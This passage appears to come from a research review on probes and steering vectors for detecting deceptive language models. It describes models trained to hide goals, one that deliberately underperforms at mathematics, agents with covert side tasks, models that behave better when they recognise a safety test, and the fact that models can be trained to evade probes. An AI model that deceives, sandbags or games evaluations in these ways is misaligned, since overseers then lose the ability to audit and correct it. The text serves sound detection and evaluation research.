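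*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that more varied training data can overcome many of these problems. Its dataset has 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples, with at most 8,000 from each, so no common kind of falsehood dominates training.

At test time, the detector creates a contrast pair for each new input by adding a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and inserting the answer "Yes" in one copy and "No" in the other. Its score is the difference between the probe's outputs for the two copies.

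Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task. In one set of environments, the strongest probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best language model monitoring the agents' actions. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe for each of three large models caught more of the harmful steps than the monitors did. They set the thresholds for that rate on the test data, so recall in practice would probably be somewhat lower.

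Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC still varied, from 63% for a model that underperforms at mathematics to 99.7% for one that promotes a fictional cloud company. The median was 90.8%, but comparing the model's own probabilities for the two answers did about as well, at 91.3%. Much of the improvement on these models may therefore come from the follow-up question.

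The model that promotes the cloud company does so only for enterprise customers. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the probe flagged 94% of the model's denials of this goal to those customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when it talks to free users. Its denials to them would then be sincere, but an audit that used only free-tier prompts would still miss the goal.

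### Suppressing awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during the test than it would in use. Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model too often mentioned that it was being tested.

Testers can try to suppress this awareness by steering the model towards the activations it has in ordinary use. Hua and colleagues (2025) introduced the 16 contrast pairs that Heidari and colleagues used for their vector. Developers also discuss this kind of steering in their 2026 system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

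An average can make it hard to tell whether suppression works. When Heidari and colleagues steered towards the real-user side, the average rating for mentions of testing didn't consistently fall, but it was already close to zero without steering, so there was almost nothing to suppress. A useful test needs inputs on which the model shows awareness of being tested when it isn't steered.

Luikham solved the same problem for deception. The model rarely fabricated anything spontaneously (its average rating was 6.2 out of 100), so Luikham selected the scenarios in which it did and counted how many answers became honest under steering. A vector from instructed deception made the answer honest in 28 of 29 scenarios (97%), and a vector from spontaneous deception did so in 25 (86%). Random vectors did so in 35% on average, so any disturbance of that size might have caused a sizeable share of the changes.

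If steering works on only some inputs, the test result mixes steered and unsteered behaviour. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts. The model would misbehave on 200 of them in real use, but on only 20 of those 200 when it recognises a test. The vector removes this awareness on 700 prompts and does nothing on the other 300. The number of prompts with misbehaviour then depends on which prompts resist steering:

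| Prompts on which steering fails | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|
| None of the 200 | 200 |
| A random 300 of the 1,000 | about 146 |
| All of the 200 | 20 |

In the last case, steering doesn't change the result. The tester might conclude that awareness of being tested makes no difference to the model, although during tests that awareness prevents nine tenths of the misbehaviour that would occur in real use.

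The vector may also have the opposite of its intended effect, as steering vectors for other behaviours did on about a third of the questions that Braun and colleagues tested. Subtracting a vector doesn't reliably reverse the effect of adding it. In Bajwa and Poesio's role-playing scenarios, subtracting the difference-of-means vector for deception at a strength of 2 made the model judge honest transcripts as slightly more deceptive, with a score of 0.12, and subtracting the logistic-regression vector gave a score of 0.22. If, on some prompts, a vector made the model more aware of being tested, the model might behave even better on those prompts than in an ordinary test.

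A rise in misbehaviour is also ambiguous. The vector might reveal what the model would do in real use, or it might cause the misbehaviour directly, for instance by weakening refusals.

### Why averaged directions are still useful

An averaged direction takes little compute to find and use, because it uses activations that the model has already computed. It also needs little data. In Braun's thesis, 150 pairs were usually enough for a stable mean.

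An averaged direction can remain stable as training continues. Heidari and colleagues compared evaluation directions from three successive post-training stages of the Olmo 3 models. The directions had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with one another, but only 0.72 to 0.83 with the direction from the pretrained model. A developer might therefore not need a new direction after every post-training stage, but this doesn't show that the direction works on every input.

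Computing two averages leaves less room for overfitting than training a flexible classifier on a few hundred examples. The extra flexibility often helps little when the training data are narrow. In the Mistral experiments by Moustafa and colleagues, probes that used products of activation entries had an average AUROC of 0.42, compared with 0.41 for the difference of means and 0.47 for logistic regression, all worse than chance. Averaging over many pairs also has an advantage over using just one. Two probes that von Klinski and colleagues made from one pair each had AUROCs of 0.549 and 0.196 on the original persona data.

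These properties make an averaged direction suitable as a first filter before a slower and more accurate check, as in Google's system for Gemini. The filter's threshold should be much lower than that of a detector that works alone. In the example with recalls of 95% and 30%, suppose the scores follow bell curves of equal width. Raising the false-positive rate from 1% to 10% raises recall to 99.6% for the common kind and 70% for the rare kind. The second check has to run on about a tenth of all conversations, but it can remove most of the false alarms.

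A lower threshold can't recover cases that hardly affect the score. For the rare kind at right angles to the common one, recall rises only from 3% to 20%. Sending a small random sample of all conversations to the second check would at least give developers a chance to find such cases. People can also lower a probe's scores, for example by training a model to evade it.

### A checking procedure

Five checks can reveal most of the problems described here before anyone relies on a detector or a steering vector.

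1. **Measure the effect on each input.** Run each test input with the vector, without it, and with several random vectors of the same length. Report how many inputs moved in each direction and by how much. This detects reversed effects that cancel in the average, and changes that any disturbance would cause. For a vector that suppresses awareness of being tested, include inputs that the model already treats as real use. If its behaviour changes on those too, the vector does more than remove the awareness.

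2. **Calculate recall by cluster.** Fix the threshold on ordinary conversations, then calculate recall for each known kind of case and for clusters of similar activation differences. Calculate the false-positive rate for each kind of honest conversation as well. This detects hidden groups and thresholds that don't transfer. Small clusters need care: catching 6 of 20 cases gives a 95% interval for recall of about 12% to 54%. With ten clusters of 20 cases and a true recall of 88.5% in each, the lowest observed recall would still be about 77% on average, so a weak cluster needs confirmation on new cases.

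3. **Plot the scores by token position.** Do this for missed cases and false alarms, at several layers and text lengths. A brief peak in a missed case suggests that the pooling rule diluted the signal. If there is no peak at any token, the direction or the layer is probably wrong. In harmless text, an isolated peak on a technical term suggests that the probe reacts to vocabulary.

4. **Hold out whole kinds of case.** Train the detector without one kind of deception, test it on that kind, and repeat for the others. A random split can't detect this failure, because it puts every kind in both halves. Honest and deceptive test answers should also share the same system prompt, as in the experiment by von Klinski and colleagues, so that the detector can't succeed by recognising the prompt.

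5. **Run the analysis on simulated data with a known answer.** Take activations from honest text and add an artificial signal to some of them. In one version, use the same direction for every positive case, and in another, give 10% of them a different direction. Also vary the token position and strength of the signal. The analysis should find the hidden group in the second version and none in the first. This detects mistakes in the other checks, such as clusters that k-means creates from a single group. As in van Rooyen's audit, the simulated inputs should differ from one another as much as real ones do. Artificial text provides a further test. When Natarajan and colleagues generated examples of 16 known kinds of deception, the probe intended for each kind ranked among the best three for only eight of them.
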